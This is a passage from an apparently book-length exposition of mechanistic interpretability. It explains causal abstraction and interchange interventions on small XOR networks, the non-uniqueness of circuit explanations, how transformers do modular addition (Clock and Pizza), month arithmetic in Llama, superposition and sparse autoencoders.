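The outputs are identical for all four inputs, so only an intervention on the intermediate steps can separate A from B. *Causal abstraction* is a precise version of this test. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose it as an account of what it takes to implement an algorithm. They treat both the physical system L and the algorithm H as networks of causes. A mapping τ translates states of the system into values of the algorithm's variables, and a second mapping ω translates interventions. The algorithm is an abstraction of the system if, for every intervention i that the mapping covers,

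$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

We can intervene on the system, let it run and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention and run the algorithm. Both procedures must give the same outcome.

The intervention researchers use most is the *interchange intervention*. They patch from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base), as described earlier. They also make the same replacement in the algorithm and compare its output with the network's. The interchange accuracy is the percentage of swaps on which the two outputs agree.

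Suppose we swap h₁, with (0,0) as the base and (0,1) as the source. Under algorithm A, h₁ is 1 for the source and h₂ keeps its base value of 0, so the output changes to 1. Under algorithm B, h₁ is 0 for the source because a is 0, so the output stays at 0. The algorithms disagree on six of the 12 possible swaps of h₁ between two different inputs.

Now consider an artificial network with two hidden units, where f turns negative totals into zero as before:

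$$u_1 = f(a+b), \qquad u_2 = f(a+b-1), \qquad y = u_1 - 2u_2$$

On inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), u₁ is 0, 1, 1 and 2, and u₂ is 0, 0, 0 and 1. The output is 0, 1, 1 and 0, which is XOR. We set h₁ to 1 when u₁ is above a half and h₂ to 1 when u₂ is above a half, and we read the output the same way. Swapping the value of u₁ from input (0,1) into the run on input (0,0) gives an output of 1, as algorithm A predicts. A also predicts every other swap correctly.

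Algorithm B does not fit this network, however we map it onto the hidden units. Inputs (0,1) and (1,0) produce the same hidden activity, but B requires h₁ to be 0 for one and 1 for the other. We can therefore say that the network computes XOR by A and not by B, which we could not have learned from its outputs.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

This network is easy to explain because we designed it. Trained networks usually have more units than they need, so several explanations may fit. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data determine a single value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of networks are identifiable. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to check possible explanations one by one, which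 they did in two ways.

The first method starts with the parts. The researchers deleted units and connections in every possible combination, ran what was left as its own network, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read every unit in each circuit as a logic gate. In the two-unit network above, for example, u₁ takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2. Drawing the line between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate, and drawing it between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. The AND reading fails because both hidden units would then be 0 for (0,0) and for (0,1), which need different outputs. Many more readings survived in the trained network, an average of 535.8 per circuit and 45,543 in total. The total excludes readings that differ only by exchanging 0 and 1, like the two readings of the gate with high and low voltages.

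The second method starts with an algorithm and looks for places in the network that pass the interchange test. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms, although they had listed 56 logical formulas of limited depth for XOR. Both algorithms passed with perfect accuracy, and together they had 159 mappings. Both can pass because one group of units might serve as h₁ in A and another group as h₁ in B. No single group could do both, since A and B require different outputs after the same swap.

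The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. No network had exactly one explanation by the first method, and fewer than 2% did by the second. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had fewer units to spare, but the improvement stopped at about four gates.

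In these totals, two explanations count as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. If a network has two units that do the same job, circuits containing either or both can count separately, although an engineer would call one unit a backup. Other explanations are real rivals because they differ on which logical steps the network takes. Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity, such as choosing the smallest circuit, failed to single out one explanation, and they ask why a single extra unit should disqualify a quite different account.

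XOR is also a toy task, so they trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They could not search the whole network, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could connect to any of these, so the whole network has either no perfect circuit or at least 3,209.

### Mappings that do the work themselves

So far, each variable in the algorithm has corresponded to particular units. This requirement is often too strict for trained networks, which tend to spread information over many units. In the example with two prefrontal neurons, neither neuron alone showed the monkey's choice, but the sum of their firing rates did. Interpretability researchers therefore use a program to search for a rotation of the activity that places each variable along its own directions in the state space. They then swap values along those directions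 and rotate the result back.

Geiger and others tested this on a puzzle from animal psychology. The network receives two pairs of items and must classify them as alike if both pairs match or both mismatch. For example, a pair of circles and a pair of squares are alike because both pairs match. The obvious algorithm compares the items in each pair and then compares the two results. No set of individual units played the role of these intermediate comparisons, but directions found by rotating the network's activation space did.

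A rotation is a *linear* mapping, meaning that each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping φ can be any reversible function. To swap h₁, one translates the hidden activity of both runs, exchanges the relevant part and translates back:

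$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(\mathbf{h}_{\text{base}}) \text{ with } h_1 \text{ taken from } \phi(\mathbf{h}_{\text{source}})\big)$$

They proved that, with no limit on φ, any algorithm for a task passes the interchange test on any network that solves the task, provided four other conditions hold. The inputs must be countable, as texts are. Each layer must keep all the information about the input. Each layer must also have, for every possible output, some pattern of activity that leads to it. The network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

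We can see how this happens by adding a layer to the two-unit network. The new layer comes first and copies a and b, and the rest of the network still computes XOR by algorithm A. Suppose a researcher believes the network implements algorithm B and uses a mapping that turns the copied inputs into B's values of h₁ and h₂. These are 0 and 0 for the base (0,0), and 1 and 0 for the source (1,0). Replacing the base's h₁ with the source's gives 1 and 0, which the mapping turns back into the copied inputs (1,0). The rest of the network then outputs 1, as B predicts. If the source is (0,1) instead, its h₁ is 0, so nothing changes and the output is 0, again as B predicts.

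Some swaps produce a combination that no input produces, such as h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1. The mapping can translate this combination into any activity that makes the network output 1. Since (0,0) and (1,1) both have h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0, the mapping must also keep them apart. It can do this with slightly different activations, because activations are continuous numbers. Algorithm B then gets a perfect score on a network that computes XOR by algorithm A. The mapping itself computes "a AND NOT b", a step the network never performs.

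This trick doesn't work on the original two-unit network because its hidden layer has the same activations for (0,1) and (1,0). Larger networks usually lack this protection. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps all the information in its input, if we ignore rounding.

Their experiments went further than the theorem, which applies only to networks that solve the task. On the puzzle with two pairs, they used a second network as the mapping and got over 80% interchange accuracy from an untrained network. They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and then picks one. With a nonlinear mapping, interchange accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights.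 The largest model they used began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps of training, but a complex enough mapping gave nearly perfect interchange accuracy from the start. Linear mappings came close to perfect only once that model was fully trained.

In practice, one proposed algorithm for the puzzle stayed near 50%, apparently because the mapping network was too small to find the mapping that the theorem guarantees. The Pythia mappings also failed on sentences with names that had not appeared during fitting. They worked on new sentences with familiar names, so they had learned more than a list of answers.

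Researchers therefore face what Sutter and colleagues call a dilemma. If they allow only linear mappings, they may miss information that a network stores nonlinearly, but if they allow any mapping, they learn almost nothing from a perfect score. Users of decoders had the same difficulty, since a powerful enough classifier can itself compute what it is supposed to read out.

### Which mappings to admit

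Geiger and colleagues argue that even the contrived mappings show a kind of implementation, because anyone who has such a mapping can use it to control the network. To set h₁ to 1, for example, they make the corresponding change to the activations and get the output that the algorithm predicts. This control is enough for someone who thinks of causes in terms of what we can manipulate. But Geiger and colleagues distinguish between a network implementing an algorithm and the algorithm explaining the network's behaviour. They argue that a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new situations.

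Their example is a child who solves the puzzle with shapes and faces. If the child does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, we should expect a child who can tell up from down to succeed with pairs of arrows too. A mapping fitted to one set of inputs supports such a prediction only if it picks out states that the system also uses for new inputs. By this standard, the Pythia mappings that failed on unfamiliar names are poor explanations, however well they scored on familiar ones.

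It also gives a reason to prefer linear mappings without making linearity part of the definition. Geiger and colleagues cite research in which variables located by linear mappings helped predict how a model would handle variants of a task, such as judging whether a price lies in a given range when the currency changes. They knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores nonlinearly, but some small networks do store variables this way. For example, in a network that repeats a sequence of symbols, the direction of the activity encodes the symbol and the size of the activity encodes its place in the sequence.

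Requiring new predictions doesn't remove every doubtful case. A circuit for the puzzle could compare the first pair and, separately, work out the final answer from all four items in a single step, without ever comparing the second pair on its own. But the second pair matches exactly when the first pair matches and the answer is yes, or the first pair doesn't match and the answer is no. A simple translation therefore turns this circuit into the one that makes both comparisons. Geiger and colleagues accept that this circuit implements the algorithm, but think we might still refuse to explain its success by saying that it represents whether the second pair matches.

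Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, define a stricter relation that may help with such cases. It requires each mechanism in the algorithm to correspond to an arrangement of mechanisms in the system, as well as the usual match between interventions. This requirement is close to the one Kaplan and Craver set for models in neuroscience. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical examples of causal abstraction would satisfy the stricter relation.

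A perfect match is also easy to get by simplifying nothing. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that every circuit counts as an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. We may also need a less exact match to describe a network's errors. Suppose a network solves the puzzle except for one pair of different items that it treats as the same. An algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly, but by that algorithm the network is never wrong. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, we have to explain it by the simpler algorithm, which it only nearly implements. Anyone who agrees with Bechtel and Egan that representations must be able to misrepresent therefore can't always choose the algorithm with the highest score.

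### Tests on systems with known explanations

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested more than thirty measures for evaluating explanations of how a system works. They simulated ten well-understood systems, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a circuit that adds two-bit numbers and the MOS 6502, the chip that Jonas and Kording studied. For each system they wrote a correct explanation and at least one faulty version, then checked which measures distinguished the correct explanations from the faulty ones. Measures based on outputs, decoding or representational similarity were unreliable. Measures based on interventions did best, but some were better than others.

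Interchange accuracy missed four of six faults that the researchers had designed to be hard to find. In one, the system computes m = 2x and z = m + 3, while the faulty explanation has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3. Both give z = 2x + 3. Swapping in m from a run with x = 4 also gives z = 11 in both the system (8 + 3) and the explanation (⅔ × 12 + 3). Setting m directly to 6 reveals the fault, since the system then gives 9 and the explanation gives 7.

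But this explanation is wrong only because the researchers had fixed what m stands for. It would be correct if its m could stand for one and a half times the physical quantity. The same is true of one faulty account of the adder, which has 0 for the internal carry wherever the circuit has 1 and corrects for this in the next step. In both cases, as with the choice between AND and OR, a test can count one option as an error only after somebody has chosen the labels.

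Another fault is more worrying. An explanation claims that x determines m, that m determines y, and that two further parts, p and q, do nothing. In fact the system computes

$$y = m \text{ OR } (p \text{ XOR } q)$$

As long as p and q stay equal, the backup route is silent, and swapping m between runs gives exactly the results that the explanation predicts. An experimenter finds the route only by disturbing p or q, which the explanation describes as irrelevant. Méloux and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called the causal abstraction error. It is the average difference D between what the explanation predicts and what the system does, over many random interventions:

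$$\text{CAE} = \mathbb{E}\big[D(\text{predicted output},\ \text{translated output of the system})\big]$$

Only the versions of the measure that included interventions on the parts the explanation leaves out caught all six faults. For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect a faulty explanation, but rare errors require more. If an explanation is wrong for one input in a thousand, it takes about 3,000 random trials to have a 95% chance of finding an error.

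The results are less decisive for the ten larger systems. In most of them the explanation left no parts out, so there was nothing extra to disturb. Méloux and colleagues also supplied the mappings by hand. For the 6502, they compared register values after single instructions, and the faulty version had one bit of the accumulator stuck at 0. This shows that one can check an existing account of the chip, whereas Jonas and Kording asked whether the usual methods would lead anyone to such an account. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived mapping could pass their test.

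### When a second explanation matters

A second explanation counts against the first only if the two make different predictions. The engineers who describe the smoke detectors with AND and with OR will always agree about when a siren sounds. Algorithms A and B, however, predict different outputs for six of the 12 swaps of h₁. If both seem to fit the same hidden units, at least one of them is wrong there, and those six swaps will show the conflict. If each passes in a different part of a network, the network may contain both, so it would be a mistake to assume that it implements only one.

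Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that evidence generally identifies a class of explanations, whose size depends on what the investigator can do. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, an investigator can distinguish the XOR algorithms by swapping hidden values, but not by observing outputs alone.

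The claim "this network implements algorithm A" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies a mapping, a range of inputs and a set of interventions. Once these are specified, whether the claim is true doesn't depend on anyone's purpose, and for the two-unit network A is right and B is wrong. Our purposes affect which mappings and interventions we care about. I don't think non-uniqueness undermines explanations of this kind, but it does mean we can't conclude that an algorithm is how the network does it just because the algorithm passed the test.

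How much that matters depends on what the explanation is for. Any explanation that keeps predicting correctly on new inputs is enough for someone who only wants to predict a network's answers. But someone who wants to stop a behaviour by disabling a circuit needs to know whether another circuit can produce it, so a second perfect circuit is a serious problem even if it runs the same algorithm.

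## How a small network adds on a clock face

A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12, because the total goes back to zero when it reaches 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113 and then worked out its method from the weights. Thousands of rival explanations can fit a tiny XOR network, but this larger network's weights have a regular structure that makes one explanation stand out. Researchers have since argued about how much of the network that explanation covers, and whether similar networks use the same method.

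The network receives two numbers, a and b, and gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers. It has one block, with an attention step and a feed-forward step of 512 units. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

### Numbers as angles

The network places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock. A *frequency* k sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind round the circle. The number a then has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The method has three steps:

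1. The vectors for a and b supply the cosine and sine of wa and wb, which are the horizontal and vertical positions of two points on the circle.
2. The attention and feed-forward steps combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. The output layer scores each candidate answer c:

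$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

On an ordinary clock with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. The number 10 is at 300 degrees, with a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of −0.87. The number 3 is at 90 degrees, with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1. The formulas give the sum a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5, which puts it at 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The answer 1 therefore gets a score of 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 each get 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, gets −1.

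The right answer scores only 0.13 more than its neighbours here, and with 113 numbers the gap would be 0.0015. The network widens this gap by adding scores from several frequencies. If k = 5 on the 12-hour clock, neighbouring hours are 150 degrees apart, so hours 0 and 2 each score −0.87. Adding the scores from both frequencies gives the right answer a total of 2, its neighbours 0, and no wrong answer more than 1.

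### The evidence for the method

Nanda and colleagues found the circles with Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern down into waves of different frequencies. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six were strongly present in the vectors for the input numbers, and the rest of the network used five of those: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The output layer depends almost entirely on ten directions in the feed-forward units' activity, one for the cosine and one for the sine at each of the five frequencies. The cosine or sine of w(a+b) explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in activity along each direction. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explained 95% of the variance in the network's final scores.

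Ablations showed that the network depends on these waves. The researchers measured its *loss*, which is lower when the network gives the right answer a higher probability. Removing any of the five frequencies from the final scores raised the loss significantly, but removing any other frequency did not. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%, so the rest was just noise for this task. When the researchers removed the units' activity along the ten directions, the network did worse than if it had given every answer an equal chance. So the activity along these directions carries information about a+b that the output layer uses to produce the answer, which is good evidence that the activity represents the sum.

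### From memorising to generalising

The network didn't start with this method. Early in training, it got all the training pairs right but did badly on new ones, as if it had memorised a table. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

Nanda and colleagues used their explanation to look for changes before the jump. They calculated a *restricted loss*, keeping only the five frequencies in the network's scores, to measure how well the circular method works on its own. They also calculated an *excluded loss* on the training pairs, removing only those five frequencies, to measure how well the network performs without that method.

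For the first 1,400 passes, the excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network was memorising. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, accuracy hardly changed, but the restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose. The network was building the circular method and starting to rely on it even for pairs it had memorised. Its performance on new pairs didn't suddenly improve until the last stage, between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, when it removed what was left of the memorised table. The likely cause is a penalty on large weights, a common part of training, since the circular method needs smaller weights than the table. Without this penalty or something similar, the networks never generalised.

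The explanation let Nanda and colleagues see a gradual change that did not show up in the network's accuracy. However, both measures depend on knowing which five frequencies the finished network will use, and the researchers could not predict when the jump would come.

### Averaging the two points

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They called the method above the Clock. In some of their networks the attention step could not vary with the input and simply gave both numbers equal weight. These networks also placed numbers on circles, but they then took the midpoint between the two points:

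$$\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

The part in the large brackets is a direction, which depends on a+b. The factor in front is a length, which depends on a−b. On the 12-hour clock, these three pairs all add up to 1:

| Pair | Midpoint | Direction | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | (0.93, 0.25) | 15° | 0.97 |
| 11 and 2 | (0.68, 0.18) | 15° | 0.71 |
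| 10 and 3 | (0.25, 0.07) | 15° | 0.26 |

The midpoint of 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, lies on the opposite side of the circle, at 195 degrees. Doubling the angle turns both 15 and 195 degrees into 30 degrees, ignoring whole turns. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, which is why Zhong and colleagues called this method the Pizza. A network can roughly double an angle t because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. This requires only absolute values, and two ordinary units can compute each one, since |x| = f(x) + f(−x). The Clock requires multiplication, which an attention step can supply.

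The two methods give different scores:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad\qquad \text{Pizza: } \big|\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\big|\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The Pizza's signal is weak when a and b are far apart on the circle, and it vanishes when they are opposite. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, so the network cannot tell the two pairs apart, even though their sums are 8 and 10. Since 59 is odd, the trained networks had no exactly opposite pairs, but nearly opposite pairs still gave a weak signal.

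Zhong and colleagues tested for this weakness by keeping one circle at a time in a network's number vectors. With a single circle, the network with fixed attention was right on only 32.8% of pairs, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a−b. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in that network's scores, against 75% for the Clock formula. In a network with ordinary attention, accuracy did not depend on a−b. They also compared the effects of small changes to each of the two input vectors. If a network starts by averaging the vectors, changing either one must have the same effect. The similarity between the effects was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the network with ordinary attention.

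Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the influence of attention and found a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock, which came later in wider networks. They also found apparent hybrids. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which they did not analyse in detail.

### One method or two?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the Clock and the Pizza are not two different methods. They grouped the feed-forward units by frequency and examined the input to each group, in networks including those Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the supposed Clock and the Pizza, this input formed a filled disc, as midpoints do, rather than the rim of a circle. Across 703 trained networks of each design, those with ordinary attention and those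 with fixed attention were very similar in this respect. They conclude that a pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

This is strong evidence against the idea that attention finishes the multiplication before the feed-forward step begins. It is weaker evidence against Nanda and colleagues' original explanation, which divides the multiplication between the two steps. The paper's tables also show that the two designs differ strongly in how symmetrically they respond to changes in their inputs. In the networks with ordinary attention, a few units already receive a signal that depends on the sum, so attention does some of the multiplying.

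The output scores can also make a Pizza network look like a Clock network. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that the Clock formula fitted the complete scores of a Pizza network better than the Pizza formula did (98% of the variance against 86%). This happens because most units also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which adds a signal proportional to −cos(w(a−b)). The added signal is highest when a and b are opposite. On the 12-hour clock, the main signal is 0.97 for 0 and 1 but only 0.26 for 10 and 3. If the added signal has a weight of 0.4, the totals are 0.62 and 0.61, and the dependence on a−b almost disappears.

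At a more abstract level, the two kinds of network may well be doing the same thing. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) compares both to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 11 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4. In one Pizza network, a group of units favoured answers about four apart, which works like an approximate remainder, and other groups with different spacings narrowed the choice to one. This description captures what the networks have in common, but to predict which pairs a network will get wrong after losing some of its circles, we still need to know whether its signal depends on a−b.

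A network's method can also look complicated because researchers are using the wrong coordinates. Networks that multiply modulo 113 seemed to use nearly every frequency until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) wrote each number as a power of one fixed number and relabelled it with the exponent. For example, modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents, and the relabelling showed that the networks do this with a few frequencies on a circle.

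### Short proofs as a test

A fit of 95% doesn't show whether the unexplained 5% ever matters. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes the stricter standard that an explanation should help us prove that the network reaches a certain accuracy, with much less work than trying every input. Where the explanation leaves something out, we have to assume in the proof that the network behaves as badly as it could. A printout of the weights alone fails this test because we would still have to try every input.

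They tried this on 151 transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks have an attention step but no feed-forward step. They give much more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever gets the most attention. The proofs that used more of this explanation were far shorter but guaranteed less:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Approximate arithmetic operations |
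|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Treat the network's parts separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the whole explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

The guarantee was generally better for networks that matched the explanation more closely, so it measures something about the explanation's quality. The copying part was hard to compress. Gross and colleagues could see that it copied, but they could not prove how well without the heavy computation of multiplying out its weights. Small errors were also an obstacle. They largely cancel in the real network, but a proof has to assume they add up unless it includes a reason for the cancellation.

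In the modular-addition networks, the main obstacle was the feed-forward step. Earlier work had established what goes into it and what comes out, but only by running it on every pair. Yip and colleagues explained how it doubles the angle in a Pizza network. Each unit responds most strongly to midpoints in its own direction, set by an angle φ, and its output weights follow a wave shifted by 2φ. With units spread evenly round the circle, their sum approximates an integral:

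$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} f\big(\cos(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi)\big)\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The units act like the thin rectangles that students use to estimate the area under a curve.

This account let Yip and colleagues put an upper limit on the error in the main part of the calculation without running the network on every pair. They proved that the error was at most 48% to 70% of the signal, depending on the frequency. When they checked every pair, the true error was only 3% to 5%. The proven limit is much higher because the rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and nobody has found a quick way to calculate how much these errors cancel. The limit also applies only to this part of the calculation, not to the accuracy of the whole network.

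An explanation can be correct even if the guarantee it yields is loose. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why errors don't build up. If so, even a correct explanation could not yield a proof that is both short and tight. They suggest settling for guarantees about typical behaviour. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging explanations differently, by picking the shortest description from which one can reconstruct each part's behaviour to a chosen accuracy. This tolerates small errors, but someone has to decide how much error is acceptable.

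### Months in a language model

Large language models also arrange months and weekdays in circles. But in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 into February, rather than by adding on a 12-month clock.

The best evidence comes from patching between different kinds of question. When the researchers took the activity for "6+8=" from the middle of the model and put it into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". In the other direction, patching from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. Such patches produced the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time. Questions whose totals were 3 and 15 gave different numbers, although both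 totals mean March and would be the same on a 12-month clock. The model had often added correctly even when it named the wrong month, so some of its mistakes come from converting the total to a month.

Llama does use circles for the addition, but they suit decimal numbers. Llama represents the total by where it falls in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and some longer periods. The total 14, for example, is at 144 degrees on the circle for 10, at 288 degrees on the circle for 5, and at zero on the circle for 2. In layer 18, 28 feed-forward units (0.2% of that layer's units) carry out most of this computation for sums, months, weekdays and hours. Disabling them cut the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, whereas disabling all the layer's other units cut it only to 86%.

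Researchers can decode the circle of months where the month appears in the question. But at the end of the question, where the model does the addition, a circle for the answer appears only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition. A researcher who inferred the model's method from the decoded circle would therefore have been wrong. Feucht and colleagues studied only this model and did not work out how it converts 14 into February. To steer its answers with the decimal circles, they also had to make the signals ten times stronger than normal, which suggests that something else also helps determine the answer.

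### Comparing networks without explaining them

Explaining each network separately takes a lot of work, so it would help to know when an explanation of one also applies to another. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a way to find out without first describing either mechanism. The researchers make variants of network A by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They check whether A's internal activity is closer to a variant's than to network B's, and repeat the test with the roles reversed. The score is near 1 if B is as close as the variants about half the time, and 0 if the variants are always closer.

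To test the score, they wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 networks for each. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. A graded score suits cases such as the Clock and the Pizza, where whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on how much detail one includes.

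The method also gave sensible results for language models choosing the right name to complete a sentence. Earlier studies had found that the Pythia and GPT-2 families use different circuits for this task. The average score was 0.73 between Pythia models, 0.92 between GPT-2 models, and 0.13 between models from different families. If the scores are reliable, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million weights and apply the explanation to one with 2.8 billion.

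But researchers can make the variants only if they already know which parts don't matter for the task. The score also relies on overall similarity of activity, so two networks could score high because they share a strong signal, even if they compute a weaker one in different ways. The same problem arises with Lampinen and colleagues' easy and hard features.

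## The parts of a language model

Llama-3.1-8B uses 28 feed-forward units in one layer for most of its addition of numbers and months. It has 14,336 such units in each of its 32 layers, or almost 460,000 altogether. To explain more of the model in terms of representations and operations, researchers have to decide which of its parts represent something. The units, which interpretability researchers call *neurons*, are the obvious candidates. Around 2023, much of the field concluded that neurons were the wrong parts and began training second networks to find better ones. In 2026, several groups went back to neurons and found them much easier to interpret than most people had thought.

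### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A *polysemantic neuron* responds to several apparently unrelated things. A famous example, from an image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, so a researcher who labelled it "cat" would miss its response to cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), recalls two results from 2023. In a small language model at the AI company Anthropic, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, a project Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

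The leading explanation was *superposition*. On this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing each feature as a direction in the state space and letting the directions overlap. Suppose that a layer has only two neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative, and has to represent whether a text contains DNA sequences, legal language or Hebrew. It can give the three features directions 120 degrees apart:

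$$\mathbf{d}_{\text{DNA}} = (1,\ 0), \qquad \mathbf{d}_{\text{legal}} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad \mathbf{d}_{\text{Hebrew}} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

A later neuron reads a feature by multiplying each of the two activations by the feature's corresponding number, adding the products, and replacing a negative total with zero.

| The text contains | Activity | DNA reading | Legal reading | Hebrew reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
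| DNA | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Legal language | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DNA and legal language | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are perfect when the features occur one at a time. A patent on a gene, which has both DNA and legal language, gives readings at half strength, and a text with all three features gives the same readings as a text with none. So the scheme works only if the features are *sparse*, meaning that each is usually absent. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of texts, only about 1% of the texts with any of the features have more than one. Anthropic made the same point in 2023 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where it publishes its interpretability research, writing that a model can determine which combination of features produced an activation vector because the features are sparse.

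Both neurons in the example look polysemantic, because the first changes its activity for all three features and the second for two of them, yet each direction stands for one thing. Packing in more features makes them easier to confuse. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular explanation, describes two neurons that represent five concepts, including a dog, an apple and a heart. If the five directions are evenly spaced, the sum of any two that aren't neighbours points along the direction between them, so a dog together with a heart can look like an apple. Layers with thousands of neurons have far more room for directions that barely overlap.

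Chan (2024) points out in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* that superposition is only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons. The two prefrontal neurons whose sum gave the monkey's choice and whose difference gave the motion both responded to a mixture of choice and motion. But they represented only those two features, so the features did not have to overlap.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

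If features are directions, researchers need a way to find them. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites each of a model's activation vectors as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers run a great deal of text through the model, record the activation vectors **x** from one layer, and train the autoencoder on them. Its first half calculates a strength *h* for every feature in the dictionary, and its second half adds up the features' directions **d** in those strengths:

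$$\mathbf{h} = f(E\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{c}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_i h_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here *E* is a table of weights, **c** is a list of constants, and *f* turns negative totals into zero. Training adjusts all of these, and the directions, to reduce

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i h_i$$

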